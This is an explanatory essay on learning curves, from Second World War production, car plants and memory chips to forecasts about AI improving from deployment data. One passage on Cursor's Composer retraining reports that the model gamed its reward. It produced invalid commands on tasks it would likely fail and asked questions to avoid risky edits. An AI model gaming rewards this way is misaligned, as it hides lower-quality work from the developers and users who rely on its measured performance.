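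Firms already had production experience before the war, so the team estimated prewar output for the products and price indices. American firms had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, a ratio of roughly 0.2. The team therefore treated the 680 P-61 fighters built during the war as if another 136 had come before them.

To separate experience from time, they compared changes from one month to the next:

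monthly fall in log cost = h + b × monthly growth in log cumulative output

Suppose the time trend h is 2.2% and the learning exponent b is 0.217. Cost then falls by about 6.5% in a month when cumulative output grows by 20%, and by about 3.3% in a month when it grows by 5%. b can be estimated from the difference between the two months, and h from the fall that would remain at zero growth. For the 523 products, which have only two costs each, the comparison is mainly between products whose output grew at different rates.

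| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Average monthly growth in cumulative output | Learning exponent with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 54% |

These exponents correspond to learning rates of 14% for labor hours, 4% for unit costs and 7% for contract prices. In the published 2022 article, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". For labor hours, the article's *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) gives the same exponent (0.217) and trend share (33%) as the 2020 working paper.

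After the team controlled for experience and time, the monthly production rate made almost no difference in any of the three datasets. This is evidence against economies of scale as a general explanation of the wartime savings, although Mishina found a substantial scale effect at the Boeing plant.

### What the wartime estimates include

"Experience" in these equations covers anything that lowered a product's cost and grew with its cumulative output. If a larger program brought more research or better machines, the exponent includes their effect. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research records for individual products, which they expect to exaggerate the estimated effects of both experience and the time trend, but they point out that much military research went into improving weapons rather than making them cheaper. The estimates therefore suggest that large orders sped up cost reductions,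 but do not show that workers or managers learned from production.

Equipment is a particular concern for the labor series, which have no data on capital. Labor hours fell about eight times as fast as costs in the other two datasets. This may be because aircraft, which dominate the labor series, improved unusually quickly, and because machines replaced workers, which saves more labor than money. When Thompson added capital to the Liberty ship equations, the experience elasticity fell by about two-fifths. A similar correction would reduce the labor exponent from 0.217 to about 0.13, unless the time trend has already absorbed some of the effect of new machines.

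A time trend can pick up the effect of newer equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, Bahk and Gort (1993) studied individual plants and found that the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed when they included a measure of how recent each plant's equipment was (its capital vintage). Progress that seems to reach every plant in an industry over time may therefore come from newer machines. Bahk and Gort's estimates also became unstable when they added a time trend, so their data do not fully avoid the collinearity problem.

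The labor series are also the most exposed to reverse causality. Of the 152 labor series, 124 come from the aircraft industry, where Ilzetzki found that orders tended to go to plants that were already improving. Lafond and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker for individual firms, because a supplier that performed well could expect more orders. The product data should be less affected, because output is generally a national total for each product. Unit cost also includes more inputs than labor alone. The largest of the three exponents therefore comes from the data most exposed to two important confounds.

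### How fragile are the wartime results?

Output appears on both sides of these equations, so the team also tried counting cumulative output only through the previous month. The labor exponent fell from 0.217 to 0.109, and the time trend rose from 2.2% to 3.6% a month. These estimates would reduce the learning rate to about 7% and attribute more than half of the decline in hours to outside progress.

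They also tried a different correction, which keeps current experience in the equation but uses only the part of its growth that the previous month's figures can predict. This gave 0.219, almost exactly the original estimate. But the correction is valid only if earlier output has no separate effect on current hours, which is false if a plant needs a month or more to put its lessons into practice. Neither check is clearly better, so the labor data support a learning rate of somewhere between 7% and 14%, before any adjustment for equipment.

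Allowing each labor series its own time trend hardly changed the exponent, which came to 0.210. For contract prices, the same step reduced the exponent from 0.106 to −0.004, which eliminated the apparent benefit of experience. The margin of error included the original figure, but these prices provide little independent evidence of an effect. The team had already dropped the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose while those of the other services fell. Dropping it for that reason is a form of selection and probably raised the estimate.

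The results for contract prices also depend on the guesses about pre-war output. The conclusions would change little if true output were half or twice the team's estimates, but the time trend would explain the whole decline if it were only a twentieth as large. Forgetting is a smaller concern. The labor series fit best if 9% of experience is lost each month, and that assumption would raise the trend's share of the decline from 33% to 46%.

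Lafond and colleagues fitted a separate equation to each of 118 labor series. The exponents varied widely, partly because many series are short. Most estimates stayed in the same general range when a time trend was added, unlike those for Nordhaus's 34 industries. But the correlation between the estimates with and without a trend was only 0.37, and it fell to 0.16 after a correction for earlier output. An average exponent from these data is therefore a poor guide to any one product. The team advises governments to expect savings from extra orders only where a product's own history suggests them.

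### A car plant with fixed equipment

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) follows a car assembly plant for one production year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organized the workers into teams. Equipment cannot explain much of the plant's improvement, because the manufacturer installed the machines before production began and then left them essentially unchanged. The plant's computer system recorded problems at hundreds of points along the line for each of about 190,000 cars.

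Levitt and colleagues studied defects per car rather than cost, because the speed of the line often depended on demand or the holiday calendar. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 near the end of the year. The learning exponent was about 0.3, so each doubling of cumulative output cut defects per car by about 19%.

Workers could have produced such a curve simply by reporting fewer problems as the year went on. But inspectors also examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day, and the scores they gave for faults fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, with the most serious faults declining fastest.

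Steady progress over time does not explain the improvement either. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold in eight weeks and much more slowly afterward, which helps separate its effect from that of time. Adding a time trend raised the exponent from 0.28 to 0.33 in the weekly records and from 0.30 to 0.36 in the daily ones. In both sets, the estimated trend was toward slightly more defects over time. This may reflect forgetting, but equations that allowed for forgetting fitted about as well as those with a time trend.

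The direction of causation is less certain. Managers may run a new line slowly while they fix its worst problems, then speed it up as defects fall. Levitt and colleagues note that a firm dividing its time between solving problems and making cars would produce the same pattern, even if making more cars did not itself reduce defects. They tested for reverse causality by using one shift's output to predict the other's experience, and obtained similar estimates. But this cannot remove the effect of a decision to speed up both shifts at once.

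### Where the car plant kept its knowledge

The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. The second-shift workers had spent only one week watching the first shift. If the plant's knowledge had been held mainly by the first workers, the new ones should have made many of the same early mistakes. Instead, they had fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and over the year their defect rate was about 5–10% lower.

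Most of what the plant had learned must therefore have been built into things new workers could use immediately, such as tool settings, workstation layouts and the procedures managers had changed. The first shift could have taught the second some of it during the week of observation, but this would not explain why the newcomers did better. The stations with the most defects by day also tended to have the most by night, although different people worked at them. Reducing absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have lowered average defects by only about 1%.

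New versions of the car, by contrast, began with many more defects than the original version had at the time. The plant introduced the second version 17 weeks into production and the third 13 weeks later. Launching the third also raised defects on the closely related first version by almost 30%. The workers already had months of practice making cars, so much of what the plant had learned was specific to a particular product, as Benkard found for Lockheed's two versions of the L-1011.

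An analyst can badly misjudge learning by counting experience at the wrong level. A weekly curve based only on the first shift's own output has an exponent of 0.318, a learning rate of 20%. For the second shift, the exponent is 0.148 and the learning rate 10%. The second shift's rate is lower because its new workers benefited from the experience gained on cars that others had built, not because they learned more slowly in any useful sense. Cumulative output for the whole plant is a better measure of experience here, but it would be a poor one for a plant that keeps changing its products.

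The financial effect is also hard to infer from the curve, because a 19% fall in defects per doubling does not mean that the cost of a car falls by 19%. Each additional defect was associated with about 48 cents in early warranty payments, so 60 fewer defects saved the manufacturer about $29 a car, not counting later repairs or the value of a better reputation.

### Learning under pressure

If a plant improves because managers solve problems, its progress may depend on how urgently they need solutions. Ilzetzki tested this with records from 61 American aircraft plants during the Second World War, covering 204 production lines, each a combination of plant and aircraft model. The records included hours of labor on individual aircraft and the floor space in use, so he could measure *total factor productivity*, or output relative to labor and capital combined.

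To avoid reverse causality, Ilzetzki predicted each line's output from the number of aircraft of the same broad type, such as bombers or fighters, that all other lines were making that month, rather than from the line's own orders. Military strategy drove these totals, and an individual plant's efficiency had little to do with them. Demand for bombers surged after Pearl Harbor, and demand for transports grew when ground campaigns began in the Pacific and Italy. The case for fighter escorts became much stronger in August 1943, when the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, beyond the range of its fighters.

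When demand for a line's aircraft rose by 1%, the line's output per labor hour rose by about a third of 1% over the next year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount, even after Ilzetzki allowed for plants using their buildings for more hours a day. Controlling for spending on machinery made almost no difference, so new equipment does not seem to explain the gain.

If bomber plants learned from one another, higher output at other plants could have raised a line's productivity directly, as well as through the line's own orders. Ilzetzki controls for progress shared by the whole aircraft industry, but the estimate could still include the effect of lessons that spread only among makers of the same type of aircraft.

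He then compared plants already using their capacity heavily with plants that had more to spare. His main measure of utilization was the hours people worked in a plant as a share of the hours they would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. In plants with above-median initial utilization, labor productivity responded about 60% more strongly to extra demand than in the others, and total factor productivity about twice as strongly.

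Over the whole war, these plants' productivity grew no faster than that of other plants, and if anything more slowly. It grew faster only when demand increased. These plants were older on average, but the difference remained when Ilzetzki allowed for age. He found similar patterns when he measured pressure by weekly hours per worker, local wages or official reports of labor shortages. Plants were not randomly assigned to high or low utilization, so some other difference between them could still be responsible.

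Ilzetzki calls the effect "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can meet a new order by running them longer, but a plant close to its limit has to find a better method or turn the order down. Historical accounts describe aircraft makers replacing nearly handmade production with standard parts and assembly lines. His evidence suggests that plants close to their limit were more likely to make this change when demand rose. These plants also moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers in the six months after a rise in demand, while other plants did not. The labor figures include work on parts built elsewhere, so this shift did not falsely raise measured productivity. Absenteeism also rose less in plants where people already worked long hours.

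If learning came through repetition, an order for a hundred more aircraft would lower costs as much at a half-idle plant as at a busy one. Ilzetzki's results suggest that the busy plant would improve more, though the half-idle one would improve too. The results also fit Mishina's account of Boeing, where managers learned to move aircraft through a crowded plant faster.

When Ilzetzki put cumulative and current output in the same equation, the effect of experience lasted only briefly, but Lafond and colleagues found that experience mattered and current output hardly did. Part of the reason for the difference is that Ilzetzki also controlled for the previous six months of output, which removes most of a plant's recent experience. He warns that his result could be consistent with learning that fades quickly, and that his method isolates changes in current demand better than changes in cumulative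 output. A lasting increase in orders raises both, so we can't tell precisely from either study how much of the gain came from each.

### Competing makers of memory chips

Memory chips are a peacetime case where experience could plausibly matter a great deal, without the unusual orders and incentives of a war economy. When a chip is new, as much as 90% of production may be faulty. With practice, a manufacturer can reduce this to less than 10%, so the cost of each working chip falls steeply.

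Analysts long assumed that chip costs fell by 28% with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced that figure through a series of government reports to an investment bank's newsletter, which had published prices and total output from 1964 to 1975. Nobody had adjusted the figure for other factors. Irwin and Klenow instead used quarterly records of shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip. Simple curves fitted to prices and world output gave learning rates between 16% and 24%.

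Firms did not reveal their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market shares. In their model of competition,

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share/price elasticity of demand)

where marginal cost is the cost of one more chip, after subtracting the future savings that the firm expects from making it. With an elasticity of 1.8, a firm with 90% of the market has a marginal cost equal to half the price. If competitors reduce its share to 18%, its marginal cost is 90% of the price. The formula therefore attributes part of the fall in price to shrinking margins instead of learning. It assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to produce each quarter and face no limits on capacity, and the results would be less reliable if either assumption failed.

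Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much firms learn from one another. On average, a chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million. Its effective experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips. If every firm doubles its cumulative output, effective experience also doubles, and at the average learning rate of 20% the firm's cost falls by 20%. If only this firm doubles its output, its effective experience rises from 37 to 47 million and its cost falls by about 7%. The industry's learning rate would therefore greatly overstate how much one firm could lower its cost by increasing only its own output.

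Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, which weakens the case for subsidizing domestic producers to keep the benefits at home. Experience carried over from one generation of chip to the next in only two of seven cases, so a firm could lose most of its advantage within a few years, when a new chip replaced the one it knew how to make.

Irwin and Klenow's estimates from firms that produced continuously were almost identical to their main results, so the exit of weak firms does not seem to explain the curve. When they used changes associated with exchange rates and computer production to address reverse causality, the learning rate again averaged 20%, but the estimates of learning between firms became much less precise. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research after production began or on each firm's equipment, so research and equipment could still account for part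 of the effect.

Adding a time trend lowered the average learning rate only from 20% to 18%, but the estimates for the three newest chips changed much more. The rate fell from 18% to 1% for the 1-megabit chip, rose from 19% to 32% for the 4-megabit chip, and fell from 16% to 7% for the 16-megabit chip. With the trend, the rates for the five older types were all between 18% and 22%. Irwin and Klenow cite Gruber (1992), who found no significant learning for these memory chips after including current output and time. The evidence for a learning rate near 20% is therefore fairly good for the older chips but poor for the newer ones.

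### Estimates before and after controls

Adding a time trend reduced the wartime exponents by 14% for labor hours and 44% for both unit costs and contract prices. These reductions cannot simply be combined with the reduction from controlling for capital in Thompson's shipyard estimate, because new equipment arrives over time and a trend already captures some of its effect. None of the researchers in the table controlled for research spending, so the estimates in the last column may still include its effects.

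The table shows the change in each outcome when cumulative output doubles. It omits Ilzetzki's main estimates because they measure the response to current demand.

| Case | Outcome | Controls added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber (Mishina) | Labor hours | Current output and capital per labor hour | −28% | −18% |
| B-17 bomber (Mishina) | Labor hours | The same, plus record monthly output | −28% | −3.5% |
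| Liberty ships (Thompson) | Output from given labor and capital | Better data on capital | +41% | +22% |
| Electric car batteries (Barwick and colleagues, first version) | Inferred battery cost | Time trend, plant size and carmaker's experience | −13% | −7.5% |
| Wartime labor series (Lafond and colleagues) | Labor hours | Time trend | −16% | −14% |
| Wartime products (Lafond and colleagues) | Unit cost | Time trend | −7% | −4% |
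| Wartime contracts (Lafond and colleagues) | Price | Time trend | −12% | −7% |
| Car plant, daily records (Levitt and colleagues) | Defects per car | Time trend | −19% | −22% |
| Memory chips (Irwin and Klenow) | Inferred marginal cost | Time trend | −20% on average | −18% on average, from −1% to −32% |

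## How far can learning curves support numerical forecasts about AI?

After controls, estimates for bombers, batteries, memory chips and other products range from almost no learning to a gain of about a fifth per doubling of cumulative output. Forecasters now use such figures to estimate how fast robot factories could multiply. Others expect AI systems to improve quickly once they can learn from their own work. Some of these arguments depend only on the claim that experience helps, but others depend on how much it helps, and a small error in that rate becomes a large error in the forecast over many doublings.

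### What the forecasts assume

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, makes the most direct use of learning curves. It describes a future in which AI can do all human mental work and robots can build more robots. If technology stayed the same and resources were plentiful, the number of robots would double at a constant pace, which Forethought tentatively estimates at about once a year. If robots became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast. The pace of growth therefore depends on how many times production must double before cost halves.

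Forethought admits it has no reliable figure for robots, so it looks at other industries. Cost halves after 1–10 doublings in chemicals, 2–10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. From these figures, Forethought judges that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If cost halves after n doublings, the learning exponent is 1/n, so this range corresponds to learning rates between 50% and 13%. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase in robots would take if growth began at one doubling a year.

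| Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Time for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 21% | 3.9 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 7% | 7.2 years |
| Cost never falls | 0% | 10 years |

The 7% row lies outside Forethought's range but close to the controlled estimates for batteries and wartime contract prices. Growth accelerates in every row except the last, so predicting acceleration requires only a positive learning rate and enough resources. Predicting extreme speeds requires much more. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling times. For falling costs alone to take robots from one doubling a year to one a week, cost would have to fall 52-fold. That would require 52 times as many robots at a learning rate of 50%, and 380 million times as many at 13%.

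The borrowed figures for agriculture, computer chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied how much research effort, rather than production experience, technical progress requires. The difference may matter little in Forethought's scenario if AI researchers multiply along with the robots, but it would matter a great deal to a company that built more robots without doing more research.

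In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI model that keeps learning after release. Copies of the model take different jobs throughout the economy and return what they learn to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Improvement might then follow a power law in the number of copies, the same form as Wright's law, but Patel gives no exponent.

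Patel's later essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, adds that the company with the best model would attract more users, learn more from them and extend its lead. This prediction assumes only that deployment data improves models. Judging whether the lead would be large enough to matter requires the learning curve's exponent.

The same distinction appears in formal models. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) analyze two companies whose machines collect data as they work. If the companies take prices as given, sharing the data raises total welfare on any rising learning curve. Whether sharing also leads them to deploy more machines early on depends on the curve's shape. Each company buys more machines if extra data stays useful, because its machines become more valuable, but fewer if learning soon levels off, because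 it can rely on the other's data.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a market in which a company's useful data grows with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) its models process. The data also loses value as users' requests change, much as experience faded at Lockheed. Several companies keep competing if the feedback from users to data to better models is weak, but the market tips toward one company if the feedback exceeds a threshold. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how strong the feedback is, not just that it exists.

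### How errors compound

Suppose Patel's central model goes from learning from 1,000 copies to learning from 1 million, and its total experience also rises 1,000-fold. If computing power and all other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of 1,000^γ, where γ is the experience elasticity. Nobody has measured γ for such a system. The table uses elasticities from the Liberty shipyards to show how much the increase in output depends on γ. It does not predict how much AI systems will improve.

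| Shipyard estimate | Elasticity | Output after a 1,000-fold rise in experience |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, before adding the new capital data | 0.493 | 30 times as much |
| Argote and colleagues | 0.44 | 21 times |
| Thompson, with the new capital data | 0.291 | 7.5 times |
| Rapping, average | 0.23 | 4.9 times |
| Rapping, lowest (11% per doubling) | 0.15 | 2.8 times |

An elasticity of 0.11 would give only 2.1 times as much. That elasticity is close to the lower wartime labor estimate from Lafond and colleagues, but theirs describes hours per unit, so the two are not strictly comparable.

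Two forecasts that use different elasticities, γ1 and γ2, differ by a factor of X^(γ1 − γ2), where X is the factor by which experience grows. Forecasts based on Thompson's two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 after a tenfold rise in experience, 4 after a 1,000-fold rise and 16 after a millionfold rise. The larger estimate also includes gains from new cranes and workshops. A forecaster who applied that estimate to AI and then added a separate allowance for growing computing power would count the benefit of equipment twice.

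Errors multiply as well when a forecast links several elasticities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability, and calculate

strength of the feedback = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

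A result above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself. Their rough values are 1, 0.09 and 6.5, which give 0.59. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration but is probably getting stronger, and they stress how uncertain the inputs are.

The first value assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using it raises the first value to 2.1 and the result to about 1.2, which reverses the conclusion. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training, lowers the result to 0.49.

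This calculation does not use a learning curve based on cumulative output. Deployment enters the full model through a separate channel, in which a growing economy produces more data and data makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues leave that channel out of their calibration. They found very few estimates even of what AI companies spend on data.

### What else grows with deployment

Anyone who fitted a learning curve to AI would face the same confounds as in factories, in slightly different forms.

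| Confound in factories | Counterpart in AI | Effect on the apparent benefit of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | More computing power | Raises it |
| Economies of scale | Larger training runs, and serving many users at once | Raises it |
| Process research | Laboratory research on algorithms and training methods | Raises it |
| Input prices and margins | Cheaper chips and smaller markups | Raises it while prices or markups fall |
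| Exit of weak firms | Poor models disappear from use and from the data | Usually raises it |
| Reverse causality | Better and cheaper models attract more users | Raises it |
| More elaborate products | Newer models use more computation for each answer | Lowers it if the outcome is cost |
| Forgetting | Old usage data becomes less relevant | Lowers it |

Many of these factors have grown at fairly steady exponential rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If usage also grew steadily, a regression could do little to separate its effect from the effects of these other factors, as in Nordhaus's 34 industries.

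Prices show how large an uncorrected estimate could be. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of processing a million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, but these are very different models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead measured the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming, which fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

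To limit the effect of profit margins, they then looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices. An improvement of about threefold per year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

If the cumulative number of tokens served had grown tenfold a year while the price fell tenfold a year, the learning exponent would be 1 and the apparent learning rate 50%. With only the threefold improvement, the exponent would be 0.48 and the learning rate 28%. Even that lower rate would include gains from everything laboratories discovered without using deployment data.

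The threefold estimate is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it as 3.22-fold a year on the science test, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If the rate stayed constant for five years, models would become about 9 times as efficient at the low end of that interval and about 14,000 times as efficient at the high end.

The estimated price decline also depends on which models are included. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues exclude from their main sample any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score. Including every model makes the decline almost half as large. A given score became cheaper, but the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and used more tokens. A curve fitted to the best model available each year would therefore make experience appear to raise costs,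 as it did in many of the Indian price records.

Growing usage can also make a model cheaper to run through ordinary economies of scale, without any learning. A group of chips works efficiently only when it processes many requests at once. Patel roughly calculates that a large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests, and that running a personal version for one user could be more than 100 times less efficient.

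Laboratory research is hard to treat as a separate factor because its benefit may depend on computing power. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the innovations from that period on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold.

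They then compared the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, the basis of modern language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of computation, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers yields a 352-fold gain, and that a better balance between model size and training data adds another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that they could reconstruct.

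The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it extends a trend from models with at most 29 million parameters to much larger ones. If it is roughly right, a company with all the latest research but little computing power would gain far less than a curve fitted to the leading laboratories suggests. The benefit of deployment data might depend on computing power in the same way. If so, a single experience elasticity would describe only companies of a particular size.

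### Results from retraining on user data

Some companies retrain their models on what users do, which gives more direct evidence about deployment. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor rewarded suggestions that programmers accepted and penalized those they rejected. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

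Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. Most of the improvement in the acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. This spares programmers many distractions, but a learning curve based on that rate would make the change look like a large increase in useful output.

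In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues applied the same approach to a model for longer programming tasks. They could release a new version every five hours, after collecting billions of tokens from user interactions. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample size or margin of error for these results.

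The model also learned to score well without doing better work. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so it began producing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it asked questions to avoid making risky edits. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A measured gain from deployment can therefore include a loss of quality, as it did when shipyard welders hid weak joints.

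Other companies changed too much at once for their results to be used to isolate the effect of user data. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that programmers accepted suggestions from its new model 12% more often, but the company had also changed what it trained the model to do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes seven versions of a conversational model. In human comparisons with GPT-4o, its win rate rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. These versions came before the full public launch and had only small tests on users, so steady improvement between versions does not require large-scale deployment.

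A food-delivery service provides stronger evidence. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) replaced the service's customer-support model with a smaller one, which they retrained five times on its own mistakes. The share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the original model. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below the original model to 1.7 points above it. Both models served customers during the same period, so an easier mix of complaints is unlikely to explain the improvement.

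Experience was only one cause of this improvement. A more advanced outside model identified the mistakes and wrote corrections, and people approved each release. The value of deployment data also depended heavily on research into how to use it. When the team tried two other standard training methods on a small set of corrections, one broke down during training. The other produced a model that immediately handed customers to a human and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the team's own method.

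*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports a similar result from a more controlled experiment with simulated users. Each training method started from the same small language model and used two equal batches of tasks. The best method raised the test score by 3.91 points after the first batch and 1.78 after the second. Ordinary training used the same records but raised the score by only 0.58 points after the first batch. The shrinking gains fit Patel's expectation of diminishing returns, but two rounds are too few to establish a power law.

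These loops need a reliable way to recognize success. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) retrained a small model on its own valid solutions to planning problems, and performance more than doubled within five rounds. Planning solutions are easy to check, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robots too have learned best from deployment where success is easy to detect. Gains on such tasks may be a poor guide to progress in legal advice or management, where a mistake can take months to appear.

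### What robot fleets add

Robot experiments come closer to varying experience directly, because researchers can choose the number of robots. *SOP* (2026) measured how long one, two or four robots took to reach a target level of performance. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted the attempts each robot needed to reach 80% success at placing a bowl. The table shows both results multiplied by the number of robots, which gives the fleet's total experience.

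| Robots | Minutes to target (*SOP*) | Total robot-minutes | Attempts per robot (bowl task) | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | Similar to 4 robots | About 150 |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 147 | 588 |
| 8 | – | – | 64 | 512 |

Larger fleets usually learned in less time. But the four robots in *SOP* needed 65% more total experience than the single robot, and the eight robots in the bowl task needed more than three times as much as one. If learning depended only on cumulative experience, the totals in each experiment would be about the same regardless of fleet size. A larger fleet may collect data faster than the shared model can learn from it, and robots working in different conditions may also have more to learn.

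*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports much larger experiments, with up to 96 robots. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets provided more experience, and success rates generally rose with fleet size. In the most striking result, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% before the robots learned from their own work to 98.3% afterward, across 120 trials on two robots that had collected none of the data. People still labeled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment. To estimate the effect of experience alone, researchers would also have to give every fleet the same amount of training computation.

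### The experiment that would settle the exponent

Developers could measure the effect of deployment most clearly by training copies of one model on data from different numbers of uses, say zero, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million. They would fix these numbers in advance, because a better version would otherwise attract more users and so gain more experience. Every copy would get the same training computation, and researchers would choose the training method before seeing any results.

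All the copies would then attempt the same new tasks, with the same computing power for each answer. If every tenfold increase in experience raised the number of tasks completed by 26%, the experience elasticity would be 0.10, because 10^0.10 is 1.26. A 1,000-fold increase would double the number completed. If the gain shrank at each step, no single exponent would describe the curve, and extrapolating from the earlier gains would overstate the benefit of more experience.

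If all copies are trained with the same amount of computation, a copy with less deployment data needs something else to train on. Developers could repeat the deployment data it has or buy examples from human experts. Buying examples would also let them test whether models learn anything from real use that they don't learn from paid examples.

The developers should repeat the experiment with several levels of computing power, in case experience improves larger models more. In a separate version, they could let researchers use the deployment records to improve the training method. The additional gain would measure how much experience contributes by guiding research, which is still unknown for the Liberty shipyards.

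Small benefits would take many trials to detect. To detect a difference of one percentage point on tasks that the copies complete half the time, the developers would need about 39,000 trials of each copy by the usual statistical standards. A company that handles 400 million requests a day could easily run that many, but a robotics laboratory could not. Training the same model twice can also give slightly different results, so the developers would need several copies at each level of experience.

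Most published research does not address this question. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws for robots relate performance to training data, model size or computation, and do not directly describe a robot that keeps learning after deployment.

### Confounded forecasts and borrowed estimates

If AI companies keep buying computing power, hiring researchers and finding users at similar rates, a learning curve that combines the effects of all three may predict prices reasonably well. A simple time trend may do nearly as well, as it did for the 51 technologies. Removing the effects of research and hardware would make the price forecast worse for someone planning next year's spending on AI, because both effects will probably continue.

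Such a forecast could fail if one input slows while usage keeps growing. Shortages of electricity or capital could limit computing power, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue that this might also slow algorithmic progress. A curve fitted to the years of rapid investment would keep falling regardless.

Decisions about deployment need a causal estimate. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and expects companies to avoid such delays once models learn from use. Suppose a delay leaves a company with half the experience it would otherwise have had. With an elasticity of 0.493, its model would produce 29% less than it would have without the delay. The loss would be 18% with an elasticity of 0.291 and 7% with 0.11. Which figure a company used could change whether it delayed release for several more months of safety testing.

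Even a sound causal estimate from a factory might not apply to AI. Copies of a model can all receive the same update, whereas memory-chip makers learned much less from their rivals' output than from their own, which suggests that AI would learn faster. But much of Boeing's improvement came from managers who saw why work was piling up and reorganized the plant. An AI system that records millions of failures without finding their causes might learn much less. Factories also differ so widely that a forecast depends largely on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases on which it is based.

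The history of AI is only weak evidence of the size of the effect. Patel observes that earlier feedback loops, such as the one from chatbot use, did little to reduce competition among the leading companies. Deployment data may have had little value. But Patel also suggests that job changes, rumors and reverse engineering spread each company's advances to its rivals. In that case, the whole industry could have learned a great deal from deployment without any company gaining a lasting lead.
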